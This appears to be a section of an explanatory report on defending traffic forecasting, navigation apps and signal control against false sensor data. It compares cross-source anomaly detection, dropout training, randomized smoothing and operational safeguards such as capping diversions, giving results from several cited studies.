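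#### The false slowdown again

In the case study of a false 10 mph slowdown, VetTraffic forecast a speed of 60.3 mph, when the false readings were 58.6 mph and the true speed was 68.1 mph. This forecast makes a five-mile trip appear about half a minute longer than it really is, compared with more than five minutes longer when there is no defence.

The detector identified the attack and raised the corridor's suspicion score from 0 to 1. But the forecast was still much closer to the false readings than to the true speed, because the forecaster had no true reading from the corridor to use instead. The alarm might be more useful to an operator than the corrected forecast, because it shows staff which road to check.

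### Checking one source against another

A second source of data can supply the missing true reading. Wang, Wang and Ban's *Infrastructure-enabled Defense Methods against Data Poisoning Attacks on Traffic State Estimation* compared queue estimates from vehicles' travel times, which could be false, with benchmark estimates from wired loop detectors.

They used an Isolation Forest to find suspicious signal cycles. This method repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts how many cuts it takes to isolate each point. Suppose the two queue estimates differ by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 20 metres in five cycles. The first cut, placed at random between 1 and 20, has an 89% chance of falling between 3 and 20, which isolates the unusual cycle. The others usually need more cuts. The method averages the number of cuts over many random trees and treats points with a low average as anomalies. It needs no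 examples of attacks for training.

| | Simulated traffic | Real traffic data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked cycles detected | 96% | 95% |
| Alarms that were correct | 96% | 91% |
| Average error in queue length before correction | 26% | 54% |
| Average error in queue length after correction | 4% | 8% |
| False vehicles identified | 92% | 74% |

Identifying the false vehicles was harder than noticing that something was wrong, because each one had changed its data only slightly. Checking vehicles at two junctions instead of one raised the share identified by about 30%.

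These results are for estimates of current queue length, not forecasts of traffic an hour ahead. They also depend on the assumption that nobody can attack wired loops, whereas Zhang assumes that the attacker controls a few road sensors. If the loop data were false and the phone data accurate, the same check could flag the phone data as false. A forecaster that depends on loops needs phones or cameras as its second source, while a navigation app that depends on phones can use the loops.

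In *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, Wang, Hong and Ban use secured roadside units and an Isolation Forest to detect false GPS positions for vehicles. Wang reports in a dissertation that this simple detector was effective against several stealthy forms of spoofing. In *Queue Length Estimation Based Defence Against Data Poisoning Attack for Traffic Signal Control*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to test a queue-length-based defence for traffic signals.

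Coverage is a problem for all such checks. Many streets have no loops, and the project page *V2I Defense* notes that vehicles can report from beyond the range of roadside sensors. The project's approach is to score how far each vehicle can be trusted and extend that trust beyond the sensors' range. This matters for attacks like the one on I-SIG, where the false vehicle claims to be far from the junction.

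Protecting the data inside the vehicle, before the car signs its messages, would help in places sensors can't cover. A University of Michigan project at Mcity investigated using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the vehicle's hardware, to prevent such spoofing.

### Random dropping during training

An approach that takes less computation is to hide some of the data during training, so that the forecaster can't depend too much on any one input. Zhu and colleagues tried three versions, each with a 30% chance of removal. Dropout removes rows of input data, DropNode removes nodes and DropEdge removes connections. The table shows how far their query-based attack then shifted the predicted speeds, in km/h. A smaller number means a more robust model.

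| City and forecaster | No dropping | Dropout | DropNode | DropEdge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, ST-GCN | 5.46 | 5.65 | 6.86 | 11.60 |
| Los Angeles, T-GCN | 4.36 | 3.43 | 3.49 | 2.79 |
| Los Angeles, A3T-GCN | 12.74 | 3.07 | 18.59 | 6.18 |
| Hong Kong, ST-GCN | 23.34 | 11.89 | 14.53 | 25.84 |
| Hong Kong, T-GCN | 12.21 | 12.34 | 11.63 | 11.43 |
| Hong Kong, A3T-GCN | 32.86 | 41.77 | 11.44 | 91.77 |

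Dropping weakened the attack in 10 of the 18 cases and strengthened it in the other eight. The best result was for ST-GCN in Hong Kong, where dropout halved the shift and accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.2%. But DropEdge nearly tripled the shift for A3T-GCN in the same city, and although DropNode greatly improved that model's resistance to the attack, accuracy fell from 89% to 81%.

Zhu and colleagues recommend dropout, which reduced the shift in all six settings when the attacker chose nodes by PageRank. They also advise operators to test each version before deployment. Testing is the safer advice, since the same method can protect one model and weaken another.

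### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing protects a model after training. The operator adds different random noise to several copies of the input, runs the model on each and averages the results:

g(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is a separate set of random noise. A false input often works only because its values are exactly right. Noise disturbs those values, so the average forecast should move less than a single forecast would. For small enough changes to the input, one can also prove that the output stays within a given range with high probability.

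Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested randomized smoothing with 20 noisy copies of the input. Their models predicted the paths of individual road users over the next few seconds, as a self-driving car must, rather than speeds across a road network. In the attacks, a vehicle changed its path slightly to make the model mispredict its next movements.

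At German roundabouts, an attack that moved the vehicle's past positions by up to 25 centimetres raised one model's average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing reduced the error to 1.41 metres, and a version that also used noise during training reduced it to 0.49 metres. However, these defences raised the error without an attack to 0.34 and 0.38 metres respectively, about three times the original 0.12. For the other model, the best form of smoothing caused no such loss, and it improved accuracy without an attack at the roundabouts.

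*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) found that smoothing also improved general time-series forecasts under attack. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) extended smoothing to many related series, where an attacker can distort the forecast for one series by changing only the others. This is similar to distorting the forecast for a road by falsifying data from neighbouring roads.

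Adding random noise and averaging would probably do less against a false jam. If every sensor in a corridor reports 10 mph too low, the averaged readings will still be 10 mph too low. The proven protection also covers only small changes, whereas an attacker who controls a sensor can report any plausible speed.

Averaging also works poorly when traffic could develop in two different ways. If a queue will either clear, giving 60 mph, or spread, giving 20 mph, the average of 40 mph describes neither outcome. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) address this by grouping similar predictions and averaging within each group. In their driving-simulator test, the predicted distribution of paths was 27% closer to the true one than with ordinary smoothing. They didn't test traffic forecasts, and routing software would still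 need a rule for choosing between the two speeds.

### Safeguards outside the model

Operators can also limit the effects of a wrong forecast. Zhu and colleagues suggest consistency checks, blocking suspicious devices and updating the model often, though they didn't test these measures. Frequent updates should hinder an attacker who needs thousands of queries to study one version of the model. They should help less against attacks designed on a surrogate model, since those attacks still raised different forecasters' errors in Zhang's experiments.

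Before an app stops sending drivers along a major road because of a reported closure, it should seek independent confirmation. It could ask the road authority or check whether phones are still moving along the road. Waze already checks for moving phones. The false closures in Germany and Scotland show why such checks are needed, but not how well they work. Waiting for confirmation also delays the response to genuine closures, so a report of a flood or a collapsed bridge should take effect while the app checks it.

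Limiting how many drivers an app diverts could reduce the harm from a false slowdown. In the two-road example, a false delay on the highway sends all 4,000 drivers onto the local road if the app doesn't detect that the local road is filling up. If the app can divert at most 300 drivers an hour on top of the usual 600, the local road takes 33 minutes instead of 95. Total travel time falls from 380,000 vehicle-minutes to 108,750, which is less than 1% above normal.

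That result was calculated for an invented network rather than tested. Google's ten-city experiment shows that a service can deliberately change the routes of a small share of drivers, but it didn't test whether a limit protects against false data. A limit would be dangerous during a real closure because it would leave 3,100 drivers an hour heading for a blocked road, so it suits slowdowns better than closures.

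Traffic signals can fall back on a fixed timing plan when their data look suspicious, but two simulations gave opposite results on whether this helps. Switching off I-SIG during the most damaging single-vehicle attack would have reduced the delay, but switching to the fixed plan at the junction in Cologne would have lengthened the wait. An attacker there could therefore do more harm by triggering the fallback than by misleading the controller. Before making the switch automatic, an agency should compare the delay under attack with the delay under the fixed plan at its own junctions.

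Reporting forecast error by corridor is the easiest of these measures to adopt. Zhang tested it directly and found large errors that the network-wide average had hidden. Zhang could compare the forecasts with the true speeds, but an operator under attack may have only falsified sensor data. To measure the error, the operator would need travel times from another source, such as phones or a test vehicle driven along the corridor.
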